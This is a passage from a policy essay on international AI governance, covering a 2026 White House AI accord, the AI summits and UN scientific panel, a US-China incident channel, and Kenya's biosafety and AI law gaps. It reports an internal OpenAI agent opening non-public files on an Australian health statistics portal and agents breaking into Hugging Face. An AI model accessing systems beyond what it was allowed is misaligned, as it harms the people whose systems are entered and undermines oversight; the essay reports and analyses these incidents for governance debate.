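- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Under the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders, companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. The signers will meet regularly to agree on standards, and they accept that "it may make sense" to turn the measures into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For now, nobody can enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's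 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

The signers said they wanted a positive future for "the American people and the world", but they gave no other government anything to do.

| | Who signed | Addressed to | Role of other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 5,720 people, about a third of them AI or robotics researchers | AI developers in general | None in particular |
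| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | About 1,300 employees of AI companies | The US government | Partners in an international effort |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | Amodei alone | Other companies and governments | Democracies first, authoritarian states later |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and six executives | The signers' own companies | None |

In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed principles for legislation. They cover risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and the overall pace of progress. Legislation would go well beyond the accord because it could bind companies that never volunteered. He now described the international step as the United States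 seeking coordination with China while keeping its export controls. That description no longer included the other democratic governments he had mentioned in September.

### Grants in 1975 and competition in 2026

Biologists in 1975 competed too, but most of those in the United States relied on federal money, so a single agency could impose rules on them within months. AI companies raise money from investors and customers, who reward them for being first. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. If one company slows down for extra testing, a rival with a similar model can take its customers by racing ahead, and if one races, the other loses less by racing too. Both therefore race, even if both would be better off slowing down together.

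Embedded evaluators address part of this problem, since a company that can verify its rival's restraint has less reason to fear being cheated. But if the evaluators find that the rival is racing, the company has even less reason to slow down. Someone has to deter racing, and competition law may prevent rivals from doing so by agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Berg and his colleagues faced no such obstacle when they asked other biologists to defer experiments.

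AI companies are more like the biotechnology companies of the late 1970s than the scientists at Asilomar. Those biotechnology companies also had no federal grants, yet Biogen accepted Cambridge's local rules to be near Harvard and MIT. A government can similarly get an AI company to accept rules if it controls something the company wants.

Evidence about risk also goes out of date faster in AI. The NIH could relax its guidelines partly because what biologists learned about the laboratory strain of *E. coli* stayed true. AI companies replace their models often, and the results of a safety test on one model may not apply to its successor. An AI company may also be the only party that knows what its model did during training, whereas biologists published their methods and colleagues could repeat their work.

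Accidents also spread differently with AI. In the 1970s, a laboratory's neighbours were among the first at risk, and they could go to a council meeting. An AI agent with internet access can affect people on another continent who have never heard of the experiment.

### An Australian health portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the notification from emails and messages that the government later released.

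| Australian date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
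| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice and another 29 to send the email. The Australian government was responsible for only the last nine days of the delay. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman in early September, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known for weeks by then, but Altman may not have.

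On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney, Altman having declined to come. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Kwon began with an apology and said the company had learnt that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The committee's 12 members, from the Labor and Liberal parties and the independents, asked why nobody had contacted a minister. Kwon answered that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI now monitored training in real time and had recently told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, and he supported mandatory reporting. Anthropic's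 head of safeguards told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia.

OpenAI deserves some credit for searching its own records and reporting what it found, although no Australian rule required it to. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. That dependence on the company is the best argument against relying on voluntary reporting. Australians bore the risk of a test they had no part in approving, and a company in California decided when their government would hear about it. The harm was small, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy minor, but the notification would have been just as late if the agent had opened medical records before OpenAI looked.

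The White House accord, which came days after Albanese made the breach public, partly covers such cases because companies must try to stop their models from entering other systems. But none of its four layers requires a company to tell a foreign government when it fails to do so.

Australia has started to write its own rules for AI. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that on 12 October the committee advised Albanese to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and to require companies to give security agencies early access to new models if they want to train them in Australia. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate official review and announced a regulator. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply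 to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. Officials are also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm.

HeadTopics reports that the June breach broke no existing law. The federal police, however, said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty.

The committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, followed on 24 November. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains two of its proposals for companies that are hard to regulate. Laboratories that train models abroad could meet the requirement for evaluators through the network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models. Regulators could not use a company's compulsory incident report to penalise it, although they could investigate independently. This protection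 gives companies less reason to hide an accident, but it lets some careless ones off lightly. The government plans legislation for 2027, and reporting remains voluntary until it passes.

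## AI summits and the United Nations scientific panel

The network of safety institutes that Australia's committee wanted to rely on grew out of a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The host government decided whom to invite to each summit, whereas all 193 member states have a seat at the United Nations (UN), regardless of their expertise in AI. Governments have used both the summits and the UN to bring more countries into the discussion, and the texts they have agreed on so far are voluntary.

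### From Bletchley Park to Paris

In November 2023 the British government brought together 28 countries, company heads and researchers at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI, especially the danger that people would misuse the most capable models or lose control of them. All 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union (EU). The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

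Three of Africa's 54 countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American countries (Brazil and Chile) took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. This was a wider group than at the 1975 Asilomar conference, which nobody working in Africa or Latin America attended. But Britain chose the subject, and uninvited governments had no part in the summit declaration.

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Ministers agreed to work on defining thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and sixteen companies made safety pledges. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement.

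France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. The summit's statement dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", while the British government said the text did too little on global governance and national security.

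| Summit | Main subject | Who endorsed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Severe risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | Access, jobs and the environment | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Sharing the benefits of AI | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Yes | Yes |

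### India as host

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South. Its declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian government called chakras. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists among them democratising AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and training people. Another pillar, secure and trusted systems, is the closest to the subject of Bletchley. India had moved the main question from how dangerous AI might be to who would get to use it, close to the question of distribution that Asilomar's critics had wanted on the agenda.

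The number of countries endorsing the India AI Impact Summit declaration rose from 86 to 89 when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of adoption. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU a few days later. Although it is the most widely endorsed summit text, fewer than half of the UN's members support it.

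India had more power over the agenda than any developing country had at earlier summits, but it secured little that was enforceable. Fortune (2026) described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments, and wrote that some people who had hoped for a real shift in governance left with mixed feelings. The United States, which had refused to sign the Paris text, endorsed this one, giving up little because the principles were voluntary. According to Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, it opposed binding international rules during the discussions in India.

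### The safety institutes and the report for governments

The summits also led to AI safety institutes and an international network linking them. Britain and the United States each announced an institute around the time of the Bletchley meeting. The network formed in November 2024 at a meeting in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

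Kenya was the network's only founding member from the Global South, and it joined without a safety institute of its own. India announced one in January 2025 but was not a founding member. Kenya still did some useful work as a member. In 2025 the network published tests, led by Singapore, of how well language models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Without a Kenyan partner, testers in California would probably not have looked for this weakness in Kiswahili.

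The second arrangement is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an expert to an advisory panel. The countries included Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The nominees commented on drafts, but Bengio and his writers had the final say over the content. This protects the science from government interference but also limits the nominees' influence.

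### The 118 countries outside

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had meanwhile set up an advisory body of 39 experts on AI. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body counted the members of seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles;
- the G20's AI principles;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention;
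- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI;
- a G7 ministers' statement;
- the Bletchley Declaration;
- the Seoul ministers' statement.

The seven members of the G7 belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. Those 118 countries made up 61% of the UN's members.

The count is good evidence of who was present, but it left out regional agreements and everything done through the UN, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. It also included every signatory as a participant, although some had little to do with the drafting. A country outside all seven initiatives had missed few legal commitments, because only the Council of Europe's convention was meant to be binding. It had mostly missed the chance to influence the vocabulary and standards that later laws would borrow.

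The advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both by consensus in a single resolution in August 2025.

### The panel and the vote

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They assess existing research and do not make rules. More than 2,600 candidates responded to a UN open call, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. He said the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, according to Newsday.

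The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, and the vote took place on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the result and the speeches.

| Vote | Members | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| For | 117 | |
| Against | 2 (Paraguay, United States) | The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate |
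| Abstained | 2 (Tunisia, Ukraine) | Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank |
| Did not vote | 72 | |

America's allies in Europe voted for the panel, so the United States was almost alone on this question. Guterres's 40 members started their three-year term the same day, and Bengio now co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. He therefore has a leading role in both the UN panel and the summits' safety report.

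The 72 members that did not vote are harder to interpret. The essay in Envoy, by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes that small island states and smaller African countries were absent more often than others, and suggests that quiet dissatisfaction may be the reason. Small missions also have too few diplomats to attend every meeting, and the Assembly suspends the vote of countries that fall two years behind on their dues. At the same session, the Assembly noted that three countries had just paid enough to avoid that penalty. Whatever the reason, many of the governments that the panel was meant to help did not take part in appointing it.

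The panel's geographic balance is also disputed. The UN describes the members as coming from every region, and Mexico's delegate praised their "solid balance". The Envoy essay counts more than two thirds of them as originating from the Global North or holding a second nationality there, with most educated at elite North American and European universities. Both descriptions can be true, since a scientist born in Ghana who has spent thirty years in Toronto can count as an African member. That scientist may know the country's problems well, but the appointment does nothing for laboratories in Ghana.

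The panel published a preliminary report about a week before the first Dialogue, after three months of work. Its members warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI could do, and that governments might get firm evidence too late to act on it.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. That is about twice the number of countries that endorsed the New Delhi text, and the UN did not have to choose which states to include.

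In the months before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the UN's press release, carried by EIN Presswire as *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. Submissions were voluntary, so the ranking reflects the views of those most interested, but it suggests that a delegate speaking for a country may not share the priorities of other groups there.

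Delegates agreed on less than the attendance suggests. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements of the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), Japan or Türkiye, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so a member's own view could differ from the bloc's common statement. Delegates also said little about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace. The only recurring theme was universal access to the technology, which, according to EJIL: Talk!, could produce commitments.

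Few have followed so far. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said a proposed UN fund for AI would wait until the Assembly's next session and that it was too early to discuss amounts. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027.

At a UN technology summit in Geneva the same week, Baerbock was asked how the Global South could get real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". She answered that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The UN then launched a separate commission to widen access to AI, with more than 40 members from more countries than most of the summits' inner circles included. The members included heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft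 and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or academia. Sonia Livingstone, an expert on child safety at the London School of Economics, signed a letter of protest. She argues that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those whom AI has harmed.

### Priorities in Africa, Latin America and Asia

African governments set out their shared priorities in the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. The strategy's five aims for 2025 to 2030 are to use AI for development, build the skills, data and computing it needs, reduce its risks, attract investment, and cooperate within Africa and beyond. It gives priority to uses in farming, health, education and public services. It mostly discusses risks from ordinary use, such as bias against African populations, disinformation, lost jobs and damage to languages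 and cultures. A government that shares these priorities would find more to support in the New Delhi text than in the Bletchley one, although the strategy also treats safety as an African concern.

Brazil has put more weight on sovereignty. Celso Amorim, President Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, told a conference in Rio de Janeiro that Latin America and Europe were bystanders in the AI race between the United States and China. He wanted the Global South to respond through BRICS, the bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and he described data and rare earths as matters of sovereignty (Patrick, 2026, *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*). Rare earths, which are metals that electronics makers need, might give Brazil some of the leverage that Indonesia had when it withheld its flu viruses, though other countries also mine them.

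Asian positions vary at least as much. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wants his country to benefit from AI but argues that cross-border risks need international safeguards. China's delegate asked the UN panel to make capacity-building a core issue, and Iran's asked it to listen to developing countries. In July 2026 China founded its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026).

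Song Haitao, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and sits on the UN panel, told the Geneva meeting that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its security and set standards. His remarks appear in *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He added that AI agents were widening the gap and that open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered developing countries a way to meet local needs. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, so his advice also suits Chinese industry. It may still be good advice for a ministry that cannot afford to subscribe to an American model or wants to keep its data in the country.

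### A seat without expertise at home

The Envoy essay bases its main objection on the writer's time at the IAEA. Officials from developing countries took part in the agency's work, often in senior posts, while their countries had few trained specialists and weak institutions. The agency included these countries through the careers of individuals who had studied abroad and often had no suitable job to return to. The writer expects the AI panel to repeat this pattern.

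The objection is strongest for frontier AI. A delegate who wants to challenge a company's safety claim needs people who can test the model, computers to test it on, and the company's permission to examine it closely. A government can build up only the expertise largely on its own, and that takes years. Access to computing power depends partly on the US government. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from renting them there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so an Indonesian university may have to wait for US approval to get chips that an American firm can install in a data centre in Indonesia without a licence.

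The objection is weaker as a reason to give up the seat. Governments used their places in Geneva to ask for capacity, which a country without a place could not do. Many decisions about AI also do not require a supercomputer. To decide whether a chatbot may advise patients, a health ministry can check its answers in the local language, which local doctors can do better than the developer. Kenya's part in the language tests is a small example of expertise gained through membership, although it does not enable Kenya to determine whether the next frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

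### Whether large meetings neglect severe risks

The opposite objection is that large bodies lose focus on the worst dangers. The summits offer some support for this. In 2023, 28 countries signed a text about catastrophic harm, and by 2026 three times as many had endorsed a text in which security was one of seven pillars. At the UN, governments ranked capacity-building above safety.

But the wider guest list is probably not the main cause, because governments in the first small group were losing interest in safety at the same time. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name. That December the international network also dropped the word, when it still had only one member from the Global South. The American delegation, not the Group of 77, tried to stop the scientific panel. The panel, which has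 40 members from all regions, later warned that safeguards were falling behind. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the panel described existing safeguards as "unravelling", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

The best evidence against the objection came in September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed it alongside Australia, Canada, Germany and the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders and sets out their three requests:

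1. Companies should test frontier models before release and admit independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways of evaluating models.
3. UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed thresholds of capability.

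The second request combines safety and capacity, which the ranking in Geneva had treated as competing priorities. A country that can test models protects itself and can give others better early warnings. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch. Press reports do not name South Korea among the signers either, so none of the four countries that had hosted AI summits appears to have signed. Britain had started the series with a warning about catastrophe. The call is not binding, and its signers still have to negotiate the thresholds.

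Large bodies have a more serious problem with speed. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points to the UN's talks on the security of computer networks. They began in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce eleven voluntary norms, and the permanent body that now continues them still cannot bind anyone. AI models change every few months. The article suggests combining several measures instead of waiting for one treaty:

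- binding laws in the countries where frontier companies work;
- agreed thresholds that trigger testing before release;
- compulsory reporting of incidents across borders;
- a scientific body to establish the facts;
- inspection, on the IAEA's model, for the most capable systems alone.

The first of these depends almost entirely on the US and Chinese governments. The scientific body already exists, and it is the part that countries without frontier companies can most easily contribute to.

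### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, have meanwhile set up their own talks. They agreed to do so in principle during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026. At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington that September, they established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the agreement, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

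Neither version defines an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such events, and would then have to agree on how serious an event must be to count.

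US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of the dialogue. Before a November meeting in Shenzhen, he said the two countries would use it to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met there, Bessent said they had agreed that people must be involved in any major military operation using AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By his own account, this would not affect the competition for the lead in AI.

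Other countries gain something from this channel without attending, because it makes the United States less likely to mistake a runaway Chinese agent for an attack and retaliate, which would harm them too. But the channel gives them no information and no right to ask for any. Had it existed in June, it would not have covered the intrusion into Australia's health portal, since an American company's agent had entered an Australian system. Nor would it cover a similar intrusion into an Indonesian bank or a Kenyan hospital.

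The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) argues that ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, should build its own safeguards because the United States and China have agreed on no shared standards, reporting thresholds or binding limits. South-East Asia is about to run both countries' systems in its banks, ports and public offices but has no seat in their talks, and its countries differ widely in their ability to evaluate a model.

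Indian commentators see an opportunity as well as a danger. The Tribune argues that competition for markets between the United States and China limits how far they can collude and gives countries such as India some leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match either country alone, but that together they can keep a real choice between the two. That choice may narrow if the US State Department sends a letter, seen in draft by Reuters in August 2026, telling dozens of countries that joining China's AI framework would exclude them from an American-led coalition. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) relays the report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which has an interest in publicising it. A government that received such a letter could still attend the Dialogue in New York but would have less room to bargain with both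 suppliers.

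## What a country outside the United States and Britain would need

Kenya has a seat in many of the new AI bodies. It attended the Bletchley Park summit, helped found the network of safety institutes and signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. It also has a biosafety law, a regulator to apply it and courts that overrule ministers. Many lower-income countries have less, so Kenya's remaining gaps probably exist in most of them too.

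Suppose a foreign company starts selling Kenyan laboratories an AI system that helps design DNA and protein sequences. A plant breeder could use it to look for a gene that protects cassava from a virus, and a vaccine researcher could use it to redesign a protein. A malicious user might try to use it to make a pathogen more dangerous. The company has no office in Kenya and sells the system through a website.

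### Who has legal authority

The nearest law, Kenya Law's *Biosafety Act* (2009), came into force in 2011 and established the National Biosafety Authority. It covers genetically modified organisms, meaning organisms with a new combination of genetic material that someone obtained through modern biotechnology. On that wording, the law begins to apply only late in a project:

1. A laboratory buys access to the AI system. The Act does not apply, because software is not an organism.
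2. A researcher uses it to design a sequence. The Act still does not apply.
3. The researcher orders the DNA from a supplier abroad. A loose piece of DNA is not an organism either, so the main safeguard is the supplier's own screening, which is largely voluntary.
4. The researcher puts the DNA into a bacterium. This needs the Authority's written approval. Anyone who goes ahead without it risks a fine of up to 20 million shillings (roughly $150,000), ten years in prison, or both.
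5. The researcher wants to plant or release the result. This needs a further approval, after a public notice.

This may be early enough for an honest laboratory, since a genetic sequence on a computer cannot infect anyone, but it does little about a user who never intends to apply. The Act also deals mainly with accidents. It makes it an offence to use a modified organism for "unethical purposes", but it does not cover medicines for people or a dangerous natural virus stored in a freezer.

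In July 2026 the Authority told customs and plant health officers to make sure it had cleared every modified plant, animal, microorganism and veterinary vaccine entering the country. It identified the products by their tariff codes (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026), which a design sent by email does not have.

Kenya has even less law on AI. The law firm CMS writes in *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* that there is "currently no regulatory oversight of AI in Kenya", although data protection and consumer law apply to some uses. *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) summarises the government's national strategy as a plan to make the country a regional leader in AI research and innovation. A draft policy followed in July 2026. It would apply to foreign AI systems, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.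 But Issaias and Khaoma (2026) explain in *Kenya's AI Governance Framework Continues to Take Shape* that it would not be legally binding and would work through changes to existing laws.

A Kenyan senator had already proposed a binding AI law. iAfrica's *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes* (2026) describes an AI commissioner with power to investigate complaints, impose penalties and make companies change their algorithms. The bill sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems for healthcare, agriculture and security would have counted as high-risk and gone on a public register, so the register might have covered a sequence-design tool. But most of the reported offences concerned fake images and voices.

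A Senate committee rejected the bill in October 2026. Its members feared that harsh penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation (Ngugi, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026), and the committee wanted legislation to wait for the national policy. The ministry planned to send that policy to the cabinet by December and begin work on a new bill in January 2027 (Kahawatungu, *Kenya Plans AI Law in 2027 as MPs Raise Concerns Over Misinformation*, 2026). The 2026/27 budget has no money specifically for developing or regulating AI.

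### Who can test it

Kenya is better able to test modified organisms than the software that helps design them. GeneConvene lists the National Biosafety Authority, biosafety committees inside research institutions and eight other agencies in Kenya's biosafety system, along with genome-editing guidelines from 2022. Kenya also has researchers who know how such work goes wrong. Rock and colleagues describe how scientists at the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture, which has a banana laboratory in Nairobi, edited banana plants and found a marker gene inserted in the genome. A regulator could not have assumed that the edited plants contained no foreign DNA.

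Testing the AI system itself means asking it for dangerous designs and judging, without building them, whether they would work. That takes computing power, the company's cooperation and specialists in pathogens. The Biosafety Authority can demand any further information it needs from someone who applies to import a modified maize, but a software company submits no application. Kenya would have to borrow most of the expertise for these tests, perhaps through the network of safety institutes, as Australia's parliamentary committee proposed for its own country.

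Kenyan testers could still repeat the network's Kiswahili safeguard tests on this system and check whether its advice about East African crops and diseases is good.

Several organisations try to build the missing expertise. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB) grew out of a United Nations plan to give developing countries their own access to the field. Its founding governments signed the statutes in 1983, eight years after Asilomar. It has laboratories in Trieste, New Delhi and Cape Town, and offers fellowships and courses. Its research grants pay for work in the scientists' own countries, which partly answers the objection that international bodies only advance the careers of individuals who have left home.

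Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, started a biosafety and biosecurity initiative in 2019. It has drawn up a model legal framework for member states and trains and certifies specialists, including the technicians who maintain safety cabinets. This maintenance is basic but valuable work, because the cabinets protect laboratory workers only if the airflow is right. The African Biosafety Network of Expertise works on regulation. Brown and colleagues report that it was helping African countries coordinate their rules on gene drives, which could spare each government from having to find its own specialists.

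All three report what they provide, such as courses and grants, more readily than the results. A certificate does not show that a laboratory has fewer accidents. The need is well documented, though. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries, found no national oversight of dual-use research in 94% of them. These include many rich countries, so the gap is not limited to the Global South. The index relied on published documents, so it could miss informal supervision and give credit for a law that nobody enforces.

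### Who must report incidents

Kenya has a strict deadline for reporting accidental releases, but it applies to state agencies, not to universities or companies. Under the Biosafety Act, a state agency that learns of a risky unapproved release must notify the Authority within 24 hours. The agencies include the departments of public health and veterinary services and the wildlife service. An approval holder who withholds new information about a risk commits an offence, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for reporting it.

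The AI company has no duty to report unless personal data leak. If its safety staff noticed that a customer in Mombasa had spent a week trying to obtain a toxin design, they could close the account and tell nobody in Kenya. If they wanted to tell someone, they would have to guess whether to write to the biosafety regulator, the police or the committee that coordinates the response to cybercrime. Even Australia, a rich country with a national cyber security coordinator, learned of a breach 83 days late through an inbox for public tip-offs.

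### Who consults the public, and in what languages

Kenya's constitution requires public participation in making policy, and the Biosafety Act has a procedure for it. The Authority must announce an application to release a modified organism in the official gazette, two national newspapers and electronic media. Anyone can respond within 30 days, and the Authority must address relevant concerns "appropriately". The Act does not require a hearing near the site or notices in any language other than the one officials use.

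The consultation on the AI policy was harder for the public to take part in. It ran from 21 July to 4 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* (2026). *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy, invited written comments by email or post, using a template. People had to identify the provision they disliked and supply "the exact wording" of a replacement. A law firm can do that in two weeks, but a farmer in Turkana who has heard that AI may soon choose her seeds has little chance, and would need to read policy English first.

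Khusoko (2026) reports that the draft covers AI as well as blockchain, robotics and quantum computing, provided they meet two of four tests, such as rapid change or gaps in existing law. Biological design would have been one of many topics to consider in those two weeks.

A committee from several sectors wrote the draft. According to iAfrica, the Kenyan technology policy network KICTANet was the ministry's main partner, and the British High Commission in Nairobi supported the process. Nothing suggests that Britain dictated the content, but Rock and colleagues found that projects to bring modified crops to Africa often put donors' priorities ahead of farmers'.

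The chair of the Kenyan parliament's communications committee raised a related concern, asking officials whether AI built mainly in English might hasten the death of traditional languages. Relying on English also hampers consultation, because citizens cannot argue about a risk that nobody has explained in words they use.

Mali tried a better method in January 2006, when the regional assembly of Sikasso, the centre of the country's cotton growing, hosted a farmers' jury on whether Mali should grow genetically modified crops. Over five days, about 45 farmers, women and men with both small and large farms, heard and questioned expert witnesses for and against the technology, including some from abroad. Local radio broadcast the sessions in languages that listeners spoke.

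The jury rejected modified crops and wanted researchers to work on local seed and farming methods, so its verdict went beyond safety. The farmers thus had some influence over the agenda as well as a part in the discussion. The verdict was not binding, and in 2008 Mali's parliament passed a biosafety law that allowed the government to authorise such crops.

The jury improves on India's hearings on Bt brinjal mainly because its organisers chose members to reflect different kinds of farmer, whereas the speakers in India chose themselves. Forty-five people are still a small sample. One of the organising bodies, the International Institute for Environment and Development in London, had long supported farmer-led agriculture, so a sceptic could fairly ask who chose the witnesses. The method suits seeds better than software, because the jurors already knew what it costs to buy seed every year. A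 jury on an AI design tool would need more preparation, but its members would not have to understand the program to decide what the company should have to prove, whom it should compensate, and whether Kenyan laboratories need the tool enough to accept the risk.

### Who can refuse

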